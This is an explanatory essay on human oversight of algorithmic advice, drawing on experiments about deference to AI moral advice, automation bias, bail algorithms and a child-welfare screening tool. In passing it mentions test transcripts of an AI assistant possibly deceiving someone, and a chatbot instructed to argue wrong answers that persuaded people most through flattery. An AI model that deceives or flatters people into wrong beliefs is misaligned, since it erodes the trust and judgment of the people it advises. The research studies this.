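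These results mostly concern imagined or simulated advisers. Studies of text from real chatbots suggest that people's general distrust of machines may not last once they read the advice. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, a study in *Scientific Reports* found that people often preferred AI answers to moral dilemmas over human ones and saw them as more virtuous and trustworthy. That comparison measures the quality of the writing as well as attitudes to its source, whereas Myers and Everett kept the advice the same and changed only the source. People can also be persuaded by an adviser they rate as less trustworthy.

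### A right to contest and the sense of fairness

The person affected by a decision usually can't override it, but may have a right to contest it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested how such a right affects how fair a decision seems. They had 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank uses an algorithm to assess loans and has just turned down her application. The versions they read differed in whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, and whether an employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence.

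In one version, Kim could not contest the rejection. In another, she could object and send more information to whoever made the first decision. In a third, she could ask for a new decision from a different person. Participants rated how fair the procedure was, how fairly the bank informed Kim, and how fair the process was overall.

The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made the information seem fairer. Both ratings predicted how fair participants found the process overall. But the researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped. Exploratory results suggest that it may have made the process look less consistent and more biased, perhaps because participants worried about unequal treatment.

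Even when Kim could appeal, participants could still give low ratings to her voice and her influence on the outcome. A preliminary study may help explain this. When researchers asked 58 people what they would want to contest, 28 named the factors behind the decision or the weight each one carried. These contain most of a moral recommendation's values, and neither appeal clearly allowed Kim to change them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, that people affected by decisions asked for help understanding and contesting them, and for responsibility to fall on the right people.

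The evidence on appeals is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. Participants in the Yurrita study were judging a decision about a stranger's loan, and might have felt differently about losing a hospital bed themselves.

### Reassurance without reliability

Kim never appeals in the story, so the right to contest improved the ratings without correcting anything. The same could happen in a hospital that adds an override button to a faulty scoring system. The officers might feel more comfortable and follow the scores more often. If nobody pressed the button, the system would recommend the same patients as before, and the officers would follow more of its mistakes.

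The forecasting experiments make this a serious concern. People accepted the model almost as readily when they could move its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10, although a 2-percentile change could do little to correct a model that was off by 17.5. In the third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts also rated the model's accuracy more favourably relative to their own. Both groups had used the same model, but those who could adjust it had some evidence about their own forecasting that the other group lacked, which may explain part of the difference.

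In those experiments, the extra use was warranted because the model was better than most participants. Suppose instead that officers pick the right patient 80% of the time on their own, and that adding a button raises the share who follow the system from 47% to 70%, as in the second forecasting experiment, though none of them presses it. If the system is right 90% of the time, the hospital's accuracy rises from about 85% to 87%. If the system is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls from about 71% to 66%. A survey of the officers' trust might give the same results in both cases.

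An experiment could test whether an override merely reassures people or helps them judge which systems to trust by giving them a reliable system and an unreliable one, each with and without an override. If the override raised trust in both systems equally, it would only be reassuring people. If it led them to rely more on the reliable system and less on the unreliable one, it would be helping them judge. Participants would need to see how each system performed, because a confident or friendly manner can also affect trust. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people generally trusted a warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but attributed more moral agency to a competent one when the stakes were high.

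A hospital can't judge its system by the number of overrides alone. Officers may rarely override the scores because the scores are good, or only because they find it hard to depart from them. The hospital could give an independent panel the full records and enough time to review a random sample of the recommendations that officers accepted. It should also trace what happened after each override. For example, if an officer overrides A's score because A retired last year, and the hospital then corrects A's record and looks for other outdated ones, the override has made later recommendations more reliable.

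Neither check can show whether the weights in the point table are right. The hospital could show officers and patients the weights and ask whether they still accept the system. Someone who trusted it only because a doctor could overrule it might reconsider after learning that the rules bar the doctor from overruling it on moral grounds.

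## When do people notice that moral advice from a machine is wrong?

An override improves a decision only if the recommendation was wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether its officers can spot wrong recommendations needs to measure both how often they reject wrong ones and how often they reject sound ones, because officers who simply distrust the system will reject many of both.

Suppose a triage system makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two patients, and 20 are wrong. At first, officers reject one in ten of the right recommendations and one in ten of the wrong ones. The hospital then either sends officers a memo asking them to be more sceptical or trains them to check the records.

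| | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 80) | Total overrides | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 8 | 10 | 74 |
| After the memo | 4 | 16 | 20 | 68 |
| After the training | 12 | 8 | 20 | 84 |

The memo and the training both double the number of overrides, but the memo causes six more mistakes and the training prevents ten. Officers who never overrode anything would get 80 cases right, and only the trained officers do better.

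Researchers can measure the two rates only if they know which recommendations are wrong. With moral advice they usually don't, so the most relevant experiments measure how much advice influences people and whether bad advice influences them less.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses dilemmas that someone might bring to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

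In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Each participant saw only advice for the selfish option or only advice for the altruistic one. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider between the two options.

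People who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read the altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Since nobody answered without advice, this study can't show how far either kind of advice moved people from their own views.

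The second study asked 490 people for their judgment before and after the advice. In between, they tried an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave some participants sensible answers, but the researchers had instructed it to be useless for others. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants noticed, rating the useless version at −33 and the sensible one at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. AdviceAI then appeared to advise them on the original dilemma, using the same text as in the first study.

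Judgments moved by 18.5 points on average, counting changes in either direction. The net shifts, worked out from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, show where people moved:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Net shift after selfish advice | Net shift after altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 17.6 points towards selfish | 6.2 points towards altruistic |
| Absurd | 17.6 points towards selfish | 11.5 points towards altruistic |

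The differences between the two rows were not significant. People who had seen the absurd answers said they trusted AdviceAI less and were less willing to follow it, but there was no sign that its advice influenced them less. The groups started from similar positions and moved in opposite directions, so the advice must have moved at least one of them away from the right answer about the laptop, whatever that answer is.

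This doesn't prove that people were careless, because a good argument is still good when it comes from an unreliable source, and participants may have judged the reasons on their merits. The third study tested that possibility with 663 people, who all used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then received advice to choose the selfish option. One group saw the original reasons. Another saw no reasons, only a recommendation padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third saw absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

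The original reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation. Taken together, those two groups moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for the original reasons. People given the absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

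Participants who saw the original reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. If the researchers had relied on these reports, they would have concluded that good reasons made the advice more persuasive. Landes and colleagues also cite a study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), which used a dilemma about sacrificing someone and likewise found that adding a justification made no difference.

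Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. A triage score that gave points for a patient's star sign would fail that check. A score based on an outdated record that listed a retired man as a bus driver would probably pass, and so would one that gave too much weight to an address, because both would look like any other score.

This explanation fits the results, but the third study varied the quality of the reasons, not the quality of the verdict. Selling the laptop online isn't wrong just because the argument for it is silly. If AdviceAI had recommended keeping the promise for equally silly reasons, people might have rejected a sound recommendation. The dilemmas were also ordinary, and Landes and colleagues think people may defer more in medical ethics, where the facts are complicated and the outcomes uncertain.

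### Questions with a known answer

Researchers can count both kinds of rejection when a question has a known answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked questions about material ranging from long reading passages to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They tested AI assistance on the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, since human judgment should matter most there. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own.

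| Model's preferred answer | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with the two suggestions | Share rejecting the model's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 23% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 39% |

People gained a statistically significant 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, and 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to reject a suggestion when the model was wrong, but 61% still adopted one. Some of them adopted a correct suggestion, because the model's second suggestion could be right when its first was wrong.

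Only 29% of the people who rejected the model's wrong suggestions found the right answer themselves. Noticing that a recommendation is wrong is enough to identify the right one when there are only two options, as with patients A and B. It helps less when a triage officer is choosing among ten patients, or when someone asks a chatbot an open question about a friendship.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as overreliance. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for that, because even a careful person can't learn much from a wrong answer, and most people got these questions wrong without help. Better evidence comes from 15 questions that most unaided people got right, but where two wrong suggestions misled the assisted group. Some of these questions involved tedious logic, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. Others were matters of taste,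 such as interpreting the humour in a cartoon caption, which is closer to moral judgment than anything else in the study.

On another 18 questions, most of the assisted group answered correctly even though both suggestions were wrong. In the deception transcripts, people often caught malicious intentions that the model had missed. However, only 46 people took part in this version of the experiment, and they were not experts in the subjects, so professionals might do better.

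Someone who uses the same adviser repeatedly might also learn when to doubt it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 questions about physics, probability, facts and logic. The questions were deliberately tricky, and students choosing between two options in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with a chatbot that the researchers had told which side to argue. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

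When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, but Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for a true answer gave the chatbot an advantage only when participants were already very confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were the hardest to persuade.

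A lack of feedback may explain why AdviceAI's record made so little difference. Participants could see that its earlier answers were absurd, but nobody showed them that following its advice led to bad moral decisions. In the Jones experiments, a bad record reduced reliance only when people learned that the chatbot had given them wrong answers. People who ask a machine for moral advice usually get no such feedback.

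Older research suggests similar limits on human checking. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before chatbots became common. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in creative work. They also did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI. People who know a task well are probably better at telling which advice to ignore. A triage officer may therefore struggle to recognize bad advice from a system that is more reliable than she is.

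### Doctors and pilots

Professionals have knowledge that students and online participants lack, but they still miss errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots complied, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only 25% made the same mistake.

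Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two failures that could produce this result. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at easily available evidence, as when a triage officer never checks whether patient A still drives a bus. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when an officer hears from the bus company that the patient has retired but assumes the score already accounts for it. A prompt to check the record might help the first officer but would do little for the second, who already has the information.

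Radiologists also followed wrong suggestions about images they could examine themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had scripted the suggestions and made errors frequent, so the drop may be a different size in a real clinic.

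Other medical studies also found that wrong advice did damage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason for longer did not restore it.

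*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a recent randomised trial. Cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. According to the paper, cardiologists identified the fabrications in most cases, and doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. In one example, the model described a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention. A cardiologist can catch that error by reading the scan report, but no document in the file would show that a triage table gives too many points for a patient's job.

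Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These scores don't show how often doctors rejected a sound suggestion, because some may never have asked for one or may have asked badly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 brought a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that doctors benefit more if they are also trained to use AI.

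### What helps people catch errors

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether she has an effective way to intervene. They include judgments about justice and fairness in human oversight. The experiments suggest five conditions that might help people catch errors, but the support for them varies and comes mostly from factual tasks.

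There is fairly good evidence that independent information helps people notice wrong advice. Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions among the radiologists, and in the Jones experiments true claims had an advantage only among people who were already confident. But most of the pilots followed the checklist even with working instruments in front of them, so operators also have to consult the information they have and be willing to act on it.

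Independent information can also help people judge the moral part of a recommendation. A doctor who has talked to patient B may know that B would refuse a ventilator, which matters more than any score. Someone who has lived in a poor neighbourhood may notice something that the people who wrote the table overlooked. Such knowledge can give an officer a specific reason to question the table, even if she still can't work out exactly how many points an address deserves.

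The evidence for having people make a judgment before they see the advice is weaker. Participants in the Jones experiments and in the last two Landes studies all answered first, and the advice still changed many of their minds. Neither project compared them with people who saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped without preventing every mistake. Xu and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced overreliance, and asking for a first answer is one way to make people think.

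This condition applies to values as easily as to facts. An officer can write down which patient she would choose, and why, before the score appears. If she changes her mind after seeing the score, she can ask whether it gave her a new fact, reminded her of a rule or merely differed from her choice. The daughter who asks a chatbot whether it would be selfish to press the hospital for a bed could do the same. The hospital could also use a record of first judgments to learn how often its system changes decisions, which it can't learn from a log of overrides.

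More time would plausibly help people notice wrong advice, but the evidence is indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that lists workload and time limits among the factors that affect automation bias, along with systems that recommend a specific action instead of helping with the analysis. None of the experiments above compared people who had plenty of time with people who had little. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that a person with an impossible workload isn't showing automation bias, since she could not reasonably have checked the advice. Time should matter for moral judgments too, since reflection can change a quick verdict. But people can also spend extra time finding arguments for an answer they have already accepted, and whether a hospital should set aside the time depends on how much staff time the review takes and what harm it prevents.

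Reasons help when people can check them. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions worked best when they made verification easier, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The Landes result fits this, since a reader has nothing to look up when checking a fluent paragraph about integrity or fair market value.

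A triage system could instead report that patient A would lose the bed without the deduction for his job. The officer can then check whether A still has the job. She can also see that the deduction reflects a value judgment about essential workers rather than a medical finding, and she could raise that judgment with the people who maintain the table. She can't tell from the explanation whether they were right to include the deduction.

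Feedback has the most direct support, because Jones and colleagues compared people who received it with people who did not. It is also the hardest condition to meet for moral advice. The closest substitute is an independent panel's review of past cases. The panel should reach its own verdict before learning what the system recommended, because the recommendation could influence the panel as it did the officer.

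Hospitals could still measure the two rejection rates for some kinds of error. They could give officers a mix of practice cases, some with no mistakes and some with planted ones, such as an outdated job or a point added where the rules subtract one. Afterwards, they could tell the officers which cases had mistakes. Good results would show that an officer can catch errors in a test, though she might behave differently with a real patient waiting.

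The weights in the table can't be checked against known correct answers, but practice cases can show whether officers are judging the weights or merely accepting them. The hospital could write a case that is evenly balanced between two patients, then recommend one patient to half its officers and the other patient to the rest, giving plausible reasons each time. If most officers in both groups accepted the recommendation, their agreement with the real system would be poor evidence that its weights are sound.

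## Do professionals' overrides make decisions better or worse?

Researchers study how professionals act when someone's liberty or safety is at stake by using records from institutions where people have received recommendations for years and could depart from them. The most detailed records come from American bail courts and child-protection agencies, whose tools predict what a defendant will do or what will happen to a child. These records provide little direct evidence about moral judgment, but they show how well people use the authority to make the final decision.

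### Bail judges and their algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial or waits in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant's risk of failing to appear in court and risk of a new arrest. The report also recommended release or detention, and the judge could override the recommendation for any reason. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

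It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped. A lenient judge may see more misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) just because she releases more people, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. For each judge they calculated:

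difference = misconduct rate among the defendants she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at the same rate

A positive difference means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking of defendants but used a different cutoff would score zero, so the measure doesn't count leniency or strictness as a mistake.

The second term includes people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. They relied on the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases show how low-scoring defendants as a group behave when free. For each score cut-off, the researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate for each judge, drew a straight line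 through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%. They used enough cut-offs to cover every judge's release rate.

On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. This is less surprising given that 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released went on to commit misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if the court had released everyone. The people judges detained therefore posed less risk, on average, than the people they released.

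The working paper was not peer-reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. These shares describe the judges as a group, and the results for individual judges are mostly too noisy to identify who belongs to the 10%, although judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore need many cases before it could choose them.

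### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm from the rest, to find out what the better judges did differently. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often. They had similar experience and political affiliations to the other group, and were no more likely to have a law degree. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

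Both groups also used the algorithm's own inputs, such as prior arrests, in almost the same way, but they used other information differently. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted much misconduct. They were more likely to release people when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though this did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

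The weaker judges also overreacted to cases in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the four shifts after hearing such a case, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, so the case was no reason to think the next defendants were more dangerous.

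Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set for release rather than from prediction. They more often required conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, those judges improved the outcome by using an option the algorithm didn't have, since it chose only between release and detention.

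### Was the judge pursuing another value?

A judge might release a defendant she considers risky because he is the only carer for two small children. If he then misses his court date, the comparison counts her decision as a mistake, even if she predicted his behaviour correctly and decided that his children mattered more. If many overrides were like this, most of the 90% might have been acting on values that the algorithm left out.

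Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim still does worse at the job the law gives her. The researchers also tested whether several other aims could explain the result.

The judges may have cared most about serious crime and tolerated missed court dates. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges may also have given up some accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, whereas such a trade-off would make them less fair. Finally, judges may have favoured certain kinds of defendants.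 The researchers repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These tests are convincing for the values they cover, but they don't cover the father in the example, because they didn't group defendants by family responsibilities. The comparison with random release helps somewhat here, because a judge who released people for reasons unrelated to risk would do about as well as a random draw. Most of these judges probably did worse than that, so any other value that influenced them must have favoured riskier defendants. Mercy towards people with troubled lives might favour them, but concern for children would do so only if parents were riskier than other defendants.

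The reply depends on the court having a single permitted aim that researchers can measure. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be harder to use in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. A moral recommendation is closer to sentencing. A hospital could similarly test whether its triage officers predict deaths better than the risk score does, if it could estimate what would have happened to the patients who didn't get a bed. But that test wouldn't assess how the officers weigh a patient's job.

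### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a better record with overrides. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation). Since August 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 using public records about the family, including past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. The original version estimated the likelihood that a court would remove the child from the home and the likelihood that someone would report the child again. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

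For some scores the tool also sets a default. In its first years, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a removal score of 18 or more. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes two current defaults. The software preselects an investigation when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. It preselects dismissal when the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

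A software fault let researchers study how call workers respond to wrong scores. Until February 2019, some database queries returned zero when the family's record held a different value. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the wrong ones tended to be too low. Workers didn't know about the fault, though they could open the records that held the correct information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017.

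| Score on the worker's screen | Which reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| High enough for the default investigation | All | 66% |
| High enough for the default investigation | Only those where the correct score was too low for the default | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Those where the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |

Workers were best at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that should have triggered the default investigation, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest screening them in was often right. When workers screened in a report with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators offered the family services in more than half the cases where that score was too low, and in 15% of the others. The county says investigators never see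 the score, so they weren't just agreeing with it.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Supervisors and workers overrode the default in 43% of the cases where the fault had triggered it, compared with 34% of all default cases. They could recognize the faulty cases to some extent, but most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged were still investigated. What the caller had said may have justified some of those investigations.

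For the same reason, the results don't show how many overrides improved a decision. In a later analysis of the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) use the term "corrective overrides" for a greater tendency to depart from the tool when it has misestimated the risk. An override can be corrective in this sense without leading to a better decision. Workers also needn't have noticed that a score was wrong. They may have read the file, listened to the caller and reached a view that happened to be closer to the correct score. The fault lasted about two and a half years, and the county might have found the missing records sooner if it had collected workers' reasons for departing from low scores.

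De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that workers may have coped well because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with the records of 76 call workers. Newer workers followed the displayed scores more closely than senior ones did, but there was no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for the fault. The researchers could not tell whether the senior workers' independence led to better decisions, because they had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated.

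### Did the workers or the tool reduce racial disparities?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) credits the Allegheny workers with making the tool's results more equal. A GroupLens account of the research with the same title (2022), written by one of the researchers, describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said that someone's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have such old records, workers who set them aside could narrow a racial gap without intending to.

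The county's 2024 review credits the tool, citing a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023). They estimated that the tool had reduced the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. They used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison.

The two claims are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compare the results of workers using the tool with those the tool would have produced alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with the results workers had been producing without it. If both are right, workers and the tool together treated families more equally than either would have alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of child-protection workers, also concludes that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions more efficient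 and more equitable.

The evidence from Allegheny calls for caution, partly because the county is answering critics of a tool it runs. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked only at the first year and a half, found that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased disparities. The fault also complicates comparisons, because it inflated scores more often for white children than for Black children. A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that children are safer, since an agency could narrow it by ignoring Black children who need help or by investigating white families who don't.

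### How caseworkers explain their disagreements

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers' reasoning, which scores and decisions alone don't show. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing families in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, and that it had no information about the family's circumstances. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to algorithms.

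These are sensible criticisms of a risk score, and the Allegheny worker made one of them too. However, the caseworkers offered them to explain disagreements, and people can give a sensible explanation for a bad override as easily as for a good one. The weaker bail judges could truthfully have said that they were considering circumstances the algorithm had missed. Judging whether a caseworker's extra information improves her decisions requires knowing what happens to the families afterwards, and a transcript of the discussion doesn't include that.

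### Doctors, guidelines and warnings

Doctors' departures from guidelines raise the same problem, even without an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2021) of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that most departures from the treatment guidelines were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. That might reflect expertise, since doctors presumably try to choose well for their own families, or it might reflect overconfidence.

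Prescribing software warns doctors many times a day about allergies or dangerous combinations of drugs, and they can dismiss each warning with a click. The share of warnings they dismiss is a poor measure of how well they are doing. Suppose that 90 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor who reads them all and dismisses 90 may have made no mistakes, while one who is tired of false alarms and dismisses all 100 unread has missed ten that mattered. To help the second doctor, a hospital would do better to remove irrelevant warnings than to make every warning harder to dismiss, which would also slow down the first doctor's 90 correct decisions.

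### When a recommendation becomes the safe choice

The bail judges overrode often, and many overrides did harm. In other cases, a professional may know something important and still follow the machine because disagreeing is risky for her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assuming that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against the recommendation, for example because it leads to an audit or a public outcry.

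In the case of bail, let *a* be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to misconduct. A judge who cares only about these costs releases a defendant if she thinks the probability of misconduct is no higher than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the algorithm recommends detention, releasing the wrong person costs her an extra amount *d*, and her limit falls to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*). If it recommends release, jailing the wrong person costs her an extra amount *e*, and the limit rises to (*a* + *e*) / (*a* + *b* + *e*). With invented values of 1 for *a*, 4 for *b*, 5 for *d* and 1 for *e*, the limits are:

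| Recommendation | Highest risk at which she releases |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Detain | 10% |
| Release | 33% |

Suppose a judge has taken account of an algorithm's recommendation and still puts a defendant's risk at 15%, low enough that by her own standards she should release him. If the algorithm recommended detention and she is afraid to go against it, she jails him anyway, and what she knows about him makes no difference. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes produce better decisions by withholding its recommendation in uncertain cases, where the judge's own knowledge is most useful. Their theoretical argument shows what would follow if judges had this fear, but not how common it is.

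Evidence from Kentucky suggests that recommendations can change decisions even when the predictions stay the same. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law introduced no recommendation. It also compared cases just above and below the line between moderate and high risk.

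The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which she estimates they had been doing in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the line. Overriding it was easy. A judge only had to give a reason, and saying a couple of words such as "flight risk" to a court officer by phone was enough.

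Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant committed a crime after release, the judge could point out that she had followed the legislature's advice. Albright's results fit this explanation and rule out that judges responded only to new information about risk. The results are also consistent with some judges changing their decisions because they thought elected legislators had the right to decide how much risk the public should bear. Those judges would be deferring on a question of values, which may be the right thing to do.

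The legislature had made a value judgment. Before the law, 32% of defendants were released without money bail, but the law recommended it for 90%. Albright points out that the state could have used the same predictions to recommend leniency for far fewer people. A triage system's advice about who should get the bed likewise combines a forecast of who will die with a value judgment, and an officer who fears blame will tend to follow both.

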